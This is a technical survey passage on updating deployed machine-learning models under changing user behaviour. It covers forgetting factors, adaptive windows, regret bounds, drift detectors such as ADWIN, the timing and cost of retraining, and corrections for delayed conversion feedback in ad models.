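The tracker's estimate is a weighted average of all past outcomes, with weights a, a(1 − a), a(1 − a)² and so on, starting from the newest. A constant step is therefore equivalent to a forgetting factor, a number λ = 1 − a, below 1, that multiplies the weight of older data at each update. In the example, λ is 0.99954. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret* (Yang, Yang and Zhang, 2026) defines the effective window as the sum 1 + λ + λ² + …, which is at most 1/(1 − λ), or about 2,200 here. Despite the name, the last 2,200 outcomes carry only 63% of the weight, and older outcomes carry the rest. An operator can choose λ by testing values on past data, as LinkedIn has done.

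A sliding window gives equal weight to the last k outcomes and none to older ones. Its noise variance is r/k, and under random drift its squared lag error is about k·q/3. The best k is therefore √(3r/q), or about 3,800 impressions in the example. The typical error is then 0.50 points instead of 0.47, so the two ways of forgetting perform almost equally well under gradual drift.

The sliding window and the tracker differ more after a sudden change. If the click rate jumps once and then stays constant, a window of 3,800 impressions contains only new data after 3,800 impressions, while the tracker's estimate is still off by 18% of the jump. The window also has to store every outcome in it, whereas the tracker stores only its current estimate. For a large model, using a sliding window means retraining on stored data, while a forgetting factor suits a model that sees each example once.

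Some common algorithms have no forgetting factor. FTRL-Proximal, for example, sums gradients over the whole stream. *Dynamic Regret via Discounted-to-Dynamic Reduction* (2026) notes that using all past information can make algorithms in this family slower to adapt. It also describes Adam as a member of the family, but one that gives less weight to older losses, which may help explain why Adam copes with change.

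### Choosing a window when the drift is unknown

The formulas so far need the size of the drift, which an operator rarely knows. They also concern one number, while a real model has many parameters to fit. For a classifier trained on the last k examples, the theory bounds the extra error, relative to the best classifier of the same type, by

√(ν/k) + k·Δ

up to constant factors. Here ν is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of model is, and Δ is the most that the distribution of examples can change from one example to the next. The sampling error √(ν/k) falls as the window grows, and the drift error k·Δ rises. The best window is proportional to (ν/Δ²)^(1/3), and the resulting error to (ν·Δ)^(1/3). If drift becomes eight times as fast, the best window shrinks to a quarter and the error doubles. A model type with eight times the VC dimension needs a window twice as long and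 also has twice the error. The cube roots appear because the bound allows for the worst case, in which every change goes in the same direction.

*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) gives a way to choose the window without knowing Δ. The algorithm starts with a window containing only the newest example. At each stage, it finds the model whose average loss differs most between the current window of k examples and the newest 2k examples. If that difference is within four times the sampling error, the algorithm doubles the window. Otherwise it stops and keeps k.

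For example, suppose the limit for a single click rate is four standard errors, and the rate is 5% over the newest 4,000 impressions and 7% over the newest 8,000. The standard error for 4,000 impressions is 0.34 percentage points, so the limit is about 1.4 points. The 2-point gap between the rates exceeds this limit, so the window stays at 4,000 impressions.

With high probability, the resulting error is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window. If the data do not drift at all, the window grows until it covers more than half of them, and the error is of almost the same order as if the algorithm had used them all. The algorithm can also do better than a window set from the true Δ. A click rate that alternates between 5.0% and 5.1% changes at every step but never moves far, so a long window does little harm, and the algorithm will detect this when it compares samples. However,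 the proof inflates the sampling error 21-fold, so the result describes how the error scales but is little guide to its size in a particular application. The theorem also assumes independent examples, but repeated visits by the same user are not independent. Comparing the samples is itself a training problem that is hard to solve exactly for many types of model.

*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) applies a related idea to the smaller problem of estimating how well a given model performs now. Recent test cases are few and old ones may mislead, so the estimate needs its own window of past data. The method picks the window with the smallest sum of statistical uncertainty and apparent bias, which it measures by how far the window's average departs from those of shorter windows. It does about as well as it would if given the time of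 the last change in behaviour. The method can also estimate the current difference between two models' losses, which helps to choose between them. An operator could use it to compare copies of a model trained with different memory lengths.

*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) also looks for the longest recent window without a significant shift. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) replaces the explicit window with wavelets, which split a series into movements on different time scales, and still reaches the best possible error rates. These methods resemble change detectors, but they use signs of change to set how much old data to keep rather than to raise an alarm.

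### Regret against fixed and moving targets

A separate body of theory drops nearly all assumptions about how the data change and measures regret. Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, set up the problem. At each step t the learner chooses weights w_t before it sees the loss function f_t, which gives the loss that any choice of weights would have suffered on that example. The regret of the previous section, measured against the best fixed weights, is called static regret. Over T examples it is

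static regret = Σ f_t(w_t) − min_w Σ f_t(w)

Online gradient descent keeps static regret over T examples to the order of √T if the losses are convex, so that every downhill path leads to a lowest point. The average regret per example is then of order 1/√T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows.

That guarantee is of little use once users change. *Efficient learning algorithms for changing environments* (Hazan and Seshadhri, 2009) gives a simple example. The outcome is 1 for the first half of a stream and −1 for the second, and the learner predicts the average of all outcomes so far. After the switch, its prediction drifts down from 1 and reaches only 0 by the end. Its squared error falls from 4 to 1 over that half, when a prediction of −1 would have had no error. Yet its static regret is tiny, because its squared error over the whole stream averages about 1, which is also the error from always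 predicting 0, the best fixed prediction.

Dynamic regret replaces the fixed weights with a sequence u_1, …, u_T that may change at every step:

dynamic regret = Σ f_t(w_t) − Σ f_t(u_t)

No learner can keep up with a sequence that jumps about freely, so the bounds depend on the path length P, the total distance that the sequence travels. Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018), in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, restate Zinkevich's result for a constant learning rate η as

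dynamic regret ≤ 7D²/(4η) + D·P/η + η·T·G²/2

where D is the width of the region in which the weights must stay and G is the greatest possible length of a gradient. Here, too, D·P/η is a cost of lag, which a higher learning rate reduces, and η·T·G²/2 is a cost of large steps, which it increases. If P were known in advance, the best η would be proportional to √((1 + P)/T), and the regret would be of order √(T(1 + P)). Zhang, Lu and Zhou prove that no algorithm can guarantee a better order. If users keep changing at a steady pace, P grows in proportion to T and so does this bound. The average loss per example then never has to approach that of the moving target, just as the click-rate tracker never gets below an error of 0.47 points.

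A sensible moving target u_t follows the click rate rather than individual clicks. If u_t is chosen to be best on example t alone, it predicts a click with certainty whenever one occurs and rules one out otherwise, so it jumps back and forth even at a constant click rate of 5%. Zhang, Lu and Zhou point out that a learner that tries to match such a target will overfit.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, limit the change in the loss functions instead of the movement of the target. Their variation budget V caps the sum, over the whole stream, of the largest change in expected loss from one step to the next. An algorithm's average regret against the best moving target can fall to zero if V grows more slowly than T, the number of examples, but not if V grows in proportion to T. For convex losses and noisy gradients, the best achievable regret is of order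 V^(1/3)·T^(2/3), or (V/T)^(1/3) per example. Ignoring constants, a change of 0.001 per example therefore means an excess loss of 0.1 per example, however long the stream. They add that V usually grows in proportion to T for the drifting systems in the literature on Kalman filters, a standard tool for following moving quantities. The drifting click rate above is such a system.

A learner with low static regret can still be used as part of a method that forgets old data. Besbes and colleagues' algorithm for convex losses forgets crudely, by restarting online gradient descent at intervals whose length depends on V.

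### Running several memories at once

An operator who does not know how fast users are changing can run several learners that forget old data at different rates and combine them according to their recent results. Zhang, Lu and Zhou's algorithm, Ader, runs copies of online gradient descent whose learning rates double from one copy to the next. It needs 11 copies for a million examples and 16 for a billion. Ader multiplies each copy's weights by that copy's share and adds the results to get its own weights. After every example, it multiplies each share by e^(−α·loss) and rescales the shares to add up to 1. With α = 1, a copy whose log loss is 0.01 lower per example than another's gains a 148-fold increase in relative share over 500 examples. Ader achieves the best possible order of dynamic regret, √(T(1 + P)), without knowing P. A refined version computes only one gradient per example, which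 all the copies use.

Hazan and Seshadhri vary the starting date instead of the learning rate. Their algorithm, Follow-the-Leading-History, starts a new learner at every step and trains it only on data from then on. To limit the number of learners, the algorithm removes most of them soon and a few much later. The learner that starts at step 1,000 lasts for 33 steps, while the one that starts at step 1,024, a power of two, lasts for 4,097. At any time, only on the order of log T learners are running, with starting dates spread over the recent and distant past. After a sudden change, the learners started since then have trained only on the new behaviour, so their shares of the combined prediction grow quickly.

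The measure of success here is adaptive regret, the highest static regret over any unbroken stretch of the stream. Follow-the-Leading-History keeps it to the order of (log T)² for a class of strongly curved losses, whereas the simple average in the example above has an adaptive regret proportional to T. In a test on random selections from 50 American shares over 1,000 trading days, the adaptive version of a trading algorithm earned one to two percentage points more a year than the original. Share prices are very different from clicks, so the test mainly shows that the method can work on real data.

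*Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) introduced learners that are close to optimal on every interval, short or long. Yang and colleagues have now shown that regret with exponentially fading weights, as set by a forgetting factor, is a weighted average of the regrets over the most recent intervals of every length, so a learner that does well on all intervals also does well for every forgetting factor at once. For convex losses, its regret bound is about √(log T) times that of a learner tuned to one known forgetting factor, which is a factor of 3.7 for T = one million examples. The extra computation is a more obvious drawback. Running ten or twenty copies of a model is practical for a small logistic regression, but probably not for an ad model with trillions of parameters.

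### From a regret bound to a deployed model

A regret bound has to hold for the worst possible stream, which can make it too loose to be a useful guide to accuracy. For example, suppose a logistic regression has 100 active features per impression, so that G is 10, and its weights stay in a region of width 10. Over a million impressions with no drift, Zinkevich's bound with the best learning rate allows an excess log loss of 0.187 per impression. At a click rate of 5%, a forecaster that always predicts 5% has a log loss of 0.199 per impression. If the target also travels a distance of 10, the permitted excess rises to 0.235, so the bound would allow the model to do worse than that trivial forecaster. Real models do far better, for reasons the bound does not explain.

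A model can have low regret and still predict badly, since even the best available weights may predict badly. Because regret is a total over time, it can also be low even if the model predicts badly for a short period, such as an afternoon. Cutler and colleagues note that regret bounds do not in general limit the error of the latest version of the model, the one users interact with.

Zinkevich's assumptions exclude many deployed systems. The loss must be convex, which is true for logistic regression but not for the neural networks in most large recommenders. The learner must also see each loss before it makes the next prediction, but a purchase can come days after the ad.

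## Deciding when to update

The operator of a deployed model can update it continuously, retrain it on a schedule, or retrain it only after an alarm. Continuous updating requires no decision about timing, but the updating system has to run all the time. A schedule is easy to plan around, though it may retrain a model that is still accurate or leave a failing one in service until the next date. An alarm comes from a drift detector, a statistical test that runs alongside the model, and is meant to save computation by triggering retraining only when users have changed. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) calls retraining on a schedule "periodic" and retraining after an alarm "informed". In a tutorial on changing data streams, Boracchi and Ditzler write that the choice between continuous adaptation and drift detection depends on the expected rate of change and the available memory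 and computing power.

### The Drift Detection Method

The Drift Detection Method raises an alarm when a model's error rate rises well above the lowest level it has reached. After each outcome, the method updates the share of wrong predictions so far, p, and its standard error

σ = √(p(1 − p)/i)

where i is the number of predictions. It also stores the lowest error rate so far, p_min, with its standard error, σ_min. It then applies two limits:

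warning, if p + σ > p_min + 2σ_min

alarm, if p + σ > p_min + 3σ_min

Suppose a model predicts whether customers will renew a subscription. It got 20% of its first 10,000 predictions wrong, which is its lowest error rate so far. Then σ_min is √(0.2 × 0.8/10,000), or 0.4 percentage points, which puts the warning level at 20.8% and the alarm level at 21.2%. Customer behaviour then changes, and the model starts to get 30% of its predictions wrong. The running error rate rises slowly because it still includes the first 10,000 predictions. On average, the warning comes after about 420 further predictions and the alarm after about 880. The method then trains a new model on the 460 or so cases between the two, which probably all reflect the new behaviour. If the error rate falls back before reaching the alarm level, the method treats the warning as false.

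The longer a model has been in service, the more slowly this method reacts. After a million predictions at a 20% error rate, it would need about 8,100 more to raise an alarm for the same change. Boracchi and Ditzler describe a variant that replaces the running error rate with an exponentially weighted one, which mainly reflects recent predictions. The operator can set the variant's threshold to give a chosen average time between false alarms.

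### ADWIN

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent errors and tries splitting it into an older and a newer part at different points. If the two parts' error rates differ by more than chance would explain, it discards the oldest cases and tests again. The window therefore grows while behaviour is stable and shrinks after a change. In its basic form, ADWIN allows a difference of up to

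ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), with 1/m = 1/n_old + 1/n_new

where n_old and n_new are the sizes of the two parts, n is their sum, and δ sets the tolerance for false alarms.

With δ = 0.002, ADWIN would detect the change in the subscription example after about 920 predictions, slightly later than the Drift Detection Method. With a million earlier predictions in the window, it would need about 1,070, far fewer than the 8,100 above.

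Small changes take much longer to detect. If the error rate rose from 20% to 22%, ADWIN would need about 27,500 new predictions to detect the change, even with a million old ones. With only 10,000 old predictions, their sampling error would keep the detection threshold above 2 percentage points however much new data arrived. Gradual drift is harder to detect because the older part of the window already contains some of the new behaviour, which makes the two parts more alike.

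### False alarms and missing outcomes

Both detectors work from prediction errors, so they cannot react before outcomes arrive. An operator can monitor the inputs instead, but this misses any concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, and it can raise alarms about harmless changes. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) reports such a case in a public dataset of 590,000 transactions. The distributions of 190 of the 428 inputs shifted between the earlier and later halves of the data, yet fraud models did not consistently lose accuracy.

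Rare outcomes also make it harder to decide when to update. Only 3.5% of those transactions were fraudulent, and the errors fluctuated so much that ADWIN used its whole retraining budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial configurations. In click prediction, the error rate is hardly worth monitoring because nearly every impression has a predicted click rate below 50%. A rule that counts these impressions as "no click" is wrong exactly as often as users click, whatever the model has learned. Log loss, or the ratio of predicted to actual clicks, would be a better signal.

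### Schedules against alarms

Dasari compared retraining policies in 3,933 simulated runs. The main stream had 10,000 examples, with a change in the correct labels starting halfway through. The operator could retrain a logistic regression 5, 10 or 20 times in total. One policy spread these retrainings evenly, one retrained whenever the error rate over the last 200 predictions exceeded 27%, and one followed ADWIN's alarms. When the model stayed fixed between retrainings, its accuracy after the change was as follows:

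| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule did best for sudden and gradual change. The error threshold's lead for recurring change was not statistically significant.

When the model also learned online from each example, average accuracy was about 77% under every retraining policy, including no retraining. Online learning helped more on some streams than on others. On network-intrusion data, an online learner that was never retrained reached 96.0%, compared with 84.4% for a fixed model retrained on a schedule. On loan defaults, the figures were 71.5% and 70.4%. Dasari added artificial changes to both datasets and made every label available immediately, which is unrealistic for loans.

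The error threshold failed mainly because it reacted to random variation. The normal error rate was 23.8%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points over 200 predictions, so a threshold of 27% was bound to produce false alarms. With fast deployment, this policy used an average of 11.7 retrainings before the change and none after it. With slower deployment, its accuracy after a sudden change rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, because no retraining could start while another was in progress, which saved part of the budget for later. ADWIN had the opposite problem, using only 30% of its budget with a fixed model and gradual change.

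Slow deployment can also disrupt a retraining schedule. In one setting, a new model was due every 500 steps, but retraining and deployment took 520, so every other retraining was skipped.

In *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, Amazon researchers Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of deciding when to retrain. They simulated a linear model with one input, whose true slope and intercept changed by random amounts after every 100 examples. One system retrained at regular intervals, and the other retrained when its error over the last 100 examples exceeded a threshold. For the same number of retrainings, the error-triggered system had clearly lower error.

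Differences between the two tests probably explain their opposite results. In Amazon's test, the outcomes followed the true line exactly, so any error was a sign of drift and there were no false alarms. Retraining was also instant and produced a perfect model. Dasari's data were noisy, and the total number of retrainings was limited, so each false alarm used up one of them. An alarm is therefore most useful when errors clearly indicate drift and a new model can go live quickly. User behaviour is usually noisy, which makes a schedule the safer default. An operator could add an alarm for large, sudden changes, a combination that Dasari leaves for future work.

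### Retraining on a time-biased sample

Retraining also requires choosing which data to use. *Temporally-Biased Sampling Schemes for Online Model Management* (Hentschel, Haas and Tian, 2019) proposes a sample that favours recent cases but keeps some old ones, as a compromise between a sliding window and the full history. In the exponential version, the chance that a case is still in the sample is proportional to e^(−λ·age). With λ = 0.058 and age counted in batches, a case from 40 batches ago is about one-tenth as likely to be in the sample as a new one.

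The simplest way to build a sample that favours recent cases is to keep each stored case with probability e^(−λ) whenever a batch arrives, then add the whole batch. The sample grows if the batches get larger. Hentschel and colleagues' main algorithm, R-TBS, caps the sample size while preserving old and new cases' relative chances of being included, even when batch sizes vary unpredictably.

The test of R-TBS used artificial data that alternated between two patterns every ten batches, with 100 cases in each batch. The model assigned each case to the most common class among its nearest neighbours in a sample of up to 1,000 cases. In the table, "worst periods" means the average error over the worst 10% of batches.

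| Training data | Average error | Error in worst periods |
|---|---|---|
| Time-biased sample (λ = 0.07) | 15.3% | 21.3% |
| Sliding window | 17.1% | 41.7% |
| Uniform sample of all past data | 25.4% | 34.8% |

The time-biased sample (R-TBS) outperformed the window mainly in the worst periods, when an old pattern returned. The test put the window at a disadvantage, because it held exactly ten batches and had just lost its last examples of the returning pattern. In a similar regression test, a window of 16 batches did about as well as R-TBS in the worst periods, but its average error was higher because it mixed the two patterns.

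The gains were smaller on 1,500 newsgroup messages, where a simulated reader's interests changed every 300 messages. The error rate was 26.2% with the time-biased sample, 28.7% with the window and 29.1% with the uniform sample.

Hentschel and colleagues also compared retraining on the time-biased sample with updating from each new batch alone. For a regression with two parameters and large changes, the mean squared error was 3.28 with retraining and 3.05 with online gradient descent. A proximal method, which refits the model to the new batch but penalises large moves from the previous parameters, had the lowest error, at 2.04. With 200 parameters and smaller changes, retraining did best with 1.39, against 1.54 for the proximal method and 6.82 for gradient descent. However, gradient descent took only one step per batch of 100 cases, and a learner that updated after every case might have done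 much better. Even so, one pass over a small amount of new data may be too little for a model with many parameters.

### Retraining as a cost decision

Drift detectors do not take into account what retraining costs or how much it would improve the model. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put both into one formula. They divide time into periods, such as weeks, and minimise

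total cost = α · (number of retrainings) + sum of the error rates in all periods

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. If retraining costs €2,000, a wrong prediction costs €0.10 and the model makes 100,000 predictions a week, α is 2,000/10,000 = 0.2. Retraining then saves money if it reduces the weekly error rates by more than 20 percentage points in total, for example by 5 points in each of the next five weeks.

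The operator has to forecast the error rates of both the current model and models that do not yet exist. Regol and colleagues fit a small linear regression to the results of a few past models. Its inputs are the training date, the date of use, the gap between them and some measures of how far the data have shifted. The regression gives a range of likely error rates, which they use to calculate a range of total costs for retraining now and for keeping the current model. The operator retrains if the 95th percentile of the cost is lower with retraining. Comparing nearly worst cases instead of averages guards against acting on an unreliable forecast. In their tests, this worked better than ignoring the uncertainty.

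The experiments compared the new method with ADWIN, two other detectors, and three versions of CARA, an earlier method that also takes costs into account. They used two synthetic datasets and five real ones, which covered electricity prices, flight delays, fake reviews, game reviews and photographs of wild animals. The new method had the lowest total cost, averaged over a range of retraining costs, on six of the seven datasets, and CARA was slightly better on flight delays.

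The electricity data show how the method responds to cost:

| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN (5% threshold) | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| Regol and colleagues' method | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Best possible schedule | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0.0 | 2.68 |

When retraining was expensive, the best possible schedule was never to retrain, and the method almost matched it. The method retrained less than half as often as it should have when retraining was cheap. It was not compared with any online learner, so the results concern only the timing of retraining.

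Regol and colleagues also derive a quick test for whether to consider retraining. Let T be the number of periods ahead, and L the most that one more period of newer training data can change the error rate. If T − √(α/L) is below 1, retraining cannot be worthwhile. With weekly periods, α = 0.2 and L = 0.01, the square root is about 4.5, so retraining is not worthwhile if the operator will replace the model within five weeks.

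### Other responses to an alarm

A system can respond to an alarm in ways other than retraining, which does harm if the cause is a fault in the data. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026), the system retrains only if a detector has raised an alarm, at least 70% of the outcomes in the planned training window have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. Otherwise it alerts a person. A new model first handles 20% of cases and then all of them, while the old model stays ready to take over again. An alert costs 5% as much as retraining, and returning to the old model costs 20% as much.

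Sadeghian and colleagues expected this policy to do at least as well as simpler ones everywhere, but it did not. On 13 streams, policies that retrained frequently did best when the penalty for retraining was low. At higher penalties, the new policy beat scheduled retraining, detector-triggered retraining and no response on four streams, each within a limited range of penalties. It retrained before any real drift only one-eighth to one-third as often as the detector-triggered policy. Because of its precautions, a full cycle from drift to accepted model takes about 6,400 cases with the default settings, which is too long if users change again sooner. When the penalty for one retraining was no more than that for one wrong prediction, removing the trial stage, and with it the option of rolling back, improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams.

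*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) gives the system a wider choice of responses. Retraining costs 12 units, restoring an earlier model 1.5, adjusting the predicted probabilities 0.2 and obtaining one label 0.05. The system requests labels for a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound exceeds 20%, the system passes cases to a fallback, such as human review, and prepares to restore an earlier model or retrain.

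On a stream of medical images from different hospitals, this system never exceeded the permitted error rate and cost 24.6 units. Scheduled retraining exceeded the limit in 9 time steps and cost 41.5 units, while raising alarms without responding to them exceeded it in 46 time steps and cost 3.2 units. But the system's guarantee needs many labels. By Lamaakal and colleagues' formula, 500 labels leave a margin of at least 13 percentage points, so the observed error rate would have to be below about 7% to certify a true rate below 20%. Those labels would cost 25 units, twice as much as a single retraining. The method would be better suited to a service where errors are dangerous than to one that ranks advertisements, where clicks provide free labels.

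### When continuous updating pays

A simple calculation gives the best interval between retrainings. Suppose each retraining costs c, and each day of model age adds g to the daily loss. Retraining every k days costs c/k per day, and staleness costs g·k/2 per day on average. The total is lowest at

k = √(2c/g)

An operator can estimate g from the decay of a frozen copy of the model, as in Yandex's test of its ad ranker.

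Consider a service that earns €100,000 a day and loses 0.1% of that for each day of model age, so g is €100. If each retraining costs €50, the best interval is one day. If data preparation and deployment take another day, the model is 1.5 days old on average, and staleness costs €150 a day. Continuous updating can save at most this €150 plus the €50 for retraining, so it is worthwhile only if building, running and monitoring it costs less than €200 a day. For a service 100 times as large, staleness alone would cost €15,000 a day, which could pay for a team of engineers.

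For a service that earns €1,000 a day, g is €1 and the best interval is ten days, so neither daily retraining nor continuous updating is worth the cost. If the operator plans to replace the model within two weeks, even one retraining costs more than it saves. Retraining also costs more than it saves if the model's accuracy does not fall with age, however much the service earns.

The calculation assumes that losses grow steadily as the model ages. If behaviour changes within hours, as during a sale or a breaking news story, even a model retrained daily may miss the whole event, and updates within minutes can be worth more than you would estimate from the average daily decay. If outcomes take weeks to arrive, continuous updating gains little over daily retraining because both use the same weeks-old outcomes.

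## Learning when outcomes arrive late

The newest examples in a stream have the least complete labels. A system usually records a click within seconds or minutes, but a purchase can follow weeks later and a refund later still. This is called delayed feedback. An operator can train on old examples whose outcomes are final or on fresh examples whose outcomes may still change.

Advertisers call the action they want, such as a purchase, a conversion. The conversion rate is the share of clicks that lead to one within a set period, the attribution window. Advertisers can make this window as short as two hours or as long as 90 days, according to Badanidiyuru, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021), in *Handling Many Conversions per Click in Modeling Delayed Feedback*. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation for Delayed Feedback Modeling via Label Correction*, give the delays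 for Taobao, Alibaba's shopping service, and for a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo:

| Time since click | Taobao conversions so far | Criteo conversions so far |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 61% | 42% |
| 12 hours | 74% | 56% |
| 1 day | 78% | 61% |
| 3 days | 85% | 71% |
| 7 days | 91% | 81% |
| 30 days | 100% | 100% |

### How missing purchases bias a model

Suppose 10% of clicks eventually lead to a purchase, and 40% of those purchases happen within a day. After one day, 1,000 clicks will have produced only 40 of their eventual 100 purchases. If the system labels the other 960 clicks as "did not buy", the model learns a conversion rate of 4% instead of 10%. Sixty of those 960 clicks are fake negatives, which are labelled as failures but will convert later. More data does not help, because each new day of clicks is mislabelled in the same way.

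Because delays differ between products, the operator can't correct the bias by multiplying every prediction by 2.5. Suppose phone cases and sofas both have a true conversion rate of 10%, but 80% of phone-case buyers and only 10% of sofa buyers decide within a day. The model learns 8% for phone cases and 1% for sofas, so it ranks sofa ads far too low. The bias also changes over time. If shoppers start to decide faster, the one-day rate rises even though no more of them buy.

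Online learning from labels assigned before outcomes arrive can be worse than not updating the model. In *Real Negatives Matter*, Gu, Sheng and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on Criteo's clicks one hour at a time and tested it on the next hour. When they labelled each click after 15 minutes and never corrected the label, the AUC was 0.7989, compared with 0.8075 for a copy that had stopped learning before the test. Log loss was also worse, at 0.6149 compared with 0.5425. On Taobao data, where 55% of conversions arrive within 15 minutes, compared with 35% on Criteo, the same procedure raised the AUC from 0.6087 to 0.6395 but made log loss slightly worse.

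### Waiting, or modelling the delay

The simplest remedy is to wait until the attribution window closes. The labels are then correct, but with a 30-day window the newest usable click is 30 days old. Gao and Yang (2022), in *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling*, expect such a wait to cause severe staleness. A shorter wait leaves some fake negatives, and each further day removes fewer of them. On Taobao, extending the wait from one day to seven raises the share of conversions seen from 78% to 91%. Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019) report in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* that in internal tests at Twitter, where the outcome was a click on a video ad, delaying updates by even five minutes could be very damaging.

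Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, introduced a way to use recent clicks without treating every missing purchase as a failure. One model estimates the probability p that a click will ever convert, and another estimates how long conversions take. If delays follow an exponential distribution with rate λ, the probability of seeing no conversion by time e is

(1 − p) + p·e^(−λe)

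where the e in the exponent's base is the usual mathematical constant. The first term covers people who will never buy, and the second covers buyers who have not bought yet. Training on this probability makes a recent non-purchase count for less than an old one. In the example above, a click without a purchase after one day still has a 6.3% chance of converting. After seven days the chance is 0.3%, and the click is almost certainly a real negative.

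The approach works well only if its assumed delay distribution fits the real delays. A single exponential curve that puts 61% of Criteo's conversions in the first day would put 2% in the first half-hour and 99.9% in the first week, but the real figures are 42% and 81%. Chapelle's model lets the rate vary with the inputs, which helps, and later methods drop the exponential assumption. The operator must still maintain a second model and, as Ktena and colleagues point out, store repeated snapshots of the data.

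### Entering a conversion twice

Ktena and colleagues avoided waiting altogether. Their system enters every example at once as a negative, and enters it again as a positive if the user later responds. For 1,000 clicks with 100 eventual purchases, the model receives 1,000 negatives and 100 positives. It therefore learns 100/1,100, or 9.1%, instead of 10%. In general, a true rate p appears as

b = p / (1 + p)

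One correction trains the model on the biased stream and converts its output b to the true rate p with p = b/(1 − b). Another uses importance weights, which multiply the loss on each example by the ratio of its true frequency to its frequency in the stream. Positives get the weight 1 + p and negatives (1 − p)(1 + p). In the example, the 100 positives count as 110 and the 1,000 negatives as 990, which restores the 10% rate. Because p is unknown, the system uses the model's current prediction in its place. Ktena and colleagues prove that the average update still moves the prediction towards the true rate.

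In a one-week live test at Twitter, the weights increased revenue per thousand ad requests by 55% and the conversion formula increased it by 54%, compared with the same network trained with ordinary log loss. The test ignored advertisers' budgets, which may have inflated the gains. The long-run bias is much smaller when outcomes are rare. At a true rate of 1%, the uncorrected stream gives an estimate of 0.99%.

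The weights correct the totals over a long period, but each fake negative still skews the model's predictions until the conversion arrives. This matters most when traffic changes suddenly. Suppose a shop normally gets 1,000 clicks an hour with a 10% conversion rate, and 40% of buyers purchase in the hour of their click and the rest in the next. When a sale triples the clicks, the first hour brings 120 purchases from new clicks and 60 from old ones, or 6 per 100 clicks. In the first hour after the sale, clicks return to 1,000 while 220 purchases arrive, or 22 per 100 clicks. The conversion rate in the model's training data therefore falls and then rises sharply, although the true rate is still 10%.

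### A short wait with later corrections

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling*, combine a short wait with re-entry. Their method, ES-DFM, labels a click after the wait and enters it again only if it converts later. The wait can be longer for expensive products, which people take more time to buy. The weights are

1 + d for positives, and (1 + d)·r for negatives

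where d is the probability that a click leads to a late conversion, and r is the probability that an apparent negative is real. With a one-day wait in the running example, d is 0.06 and r is 900/960, or 0.94.

Two additional classifiers estimate d and r from older data with complete labels, so the weights can be out of date. If only 20% of buyers now purchase within a day instead of 40%, Yang and colleagues' formula gives a long-run prediction of 9.8% when the true conversion rate is 10%, and 47% when it is 50%. Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* that such corrections often assume a stable delay pattern.

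Re-entering only conversions also gives too much weight to the inputs typical of late buyers. DEFER, Gu and colleagues' method, therefore enters real negatives a second time once the window has closed, so that every click appears exactly twice and the mix of inputs is correct. The system has to store all clicks until their second entry, although Gu and colleagues found that a three-day cut-off was enough on Criteo's data.

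Their test on Criteo shows what each step contributes:

| Training method | Wait before first use | AUC | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No online learning | – | 0.8075 | 0.5425 |
| Uncorrected labels | 15 minutes | 0.7989 | 0.6149 |
| Re-entered conversions, no weights | None | 0.8347 | 0.4302 |
| Re-entered conversions, with weights | None | 0.8348 | 0.4006 |
| ES-DFM | 15 minutes | 0.8373 | 0.3956 |
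| DEFER | 15 minutes | 0.8394 | 0.3943 |
| Final outcomes known immediately | None | 0.8429 | 0.3891 |

Re-entering conversions brings most of the improvement. Also weighting the examples makes the probabilities more accurate but hardly changes the AUC, because p/(1 + p) preserves the order of the predictions. In a live test on Alibaba's ads, DEFER raised the rate at which users added items to their carts by 8.5% compared with a pre-trained model, so the gain combines the benefits of fresh data and the corrections.

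Chen and colleagues argue that these weights are still slightly wrong, because they reduce the influence of a fake negative without giving it the positive label it should have. Their method, DEFUSE, estimates which apparent negatives are fake and then applies a separate weight to each kind of example. They report better results than ES-DFM and DEFER. In a later benchmark of purchases net of refunds, however, DEFUSE's AUC was about the same as DEFER's, and its log loss was worse than that of a model with no online learning.

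### Purchase value

Two benchmarks from January 2026, both built from Taobao data, extend the problem beyond a single yes-or-no outcome. In *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predict how much a buyer will spend in the seven days after a click. Their dataset, TRACE, covers 82 days and 7.16 million clicks that led to a purchase, and 54% of those clicks led to more than one. Immediate purchases account for only about 40% of the final value, and the total reaches just over 60% after a day.

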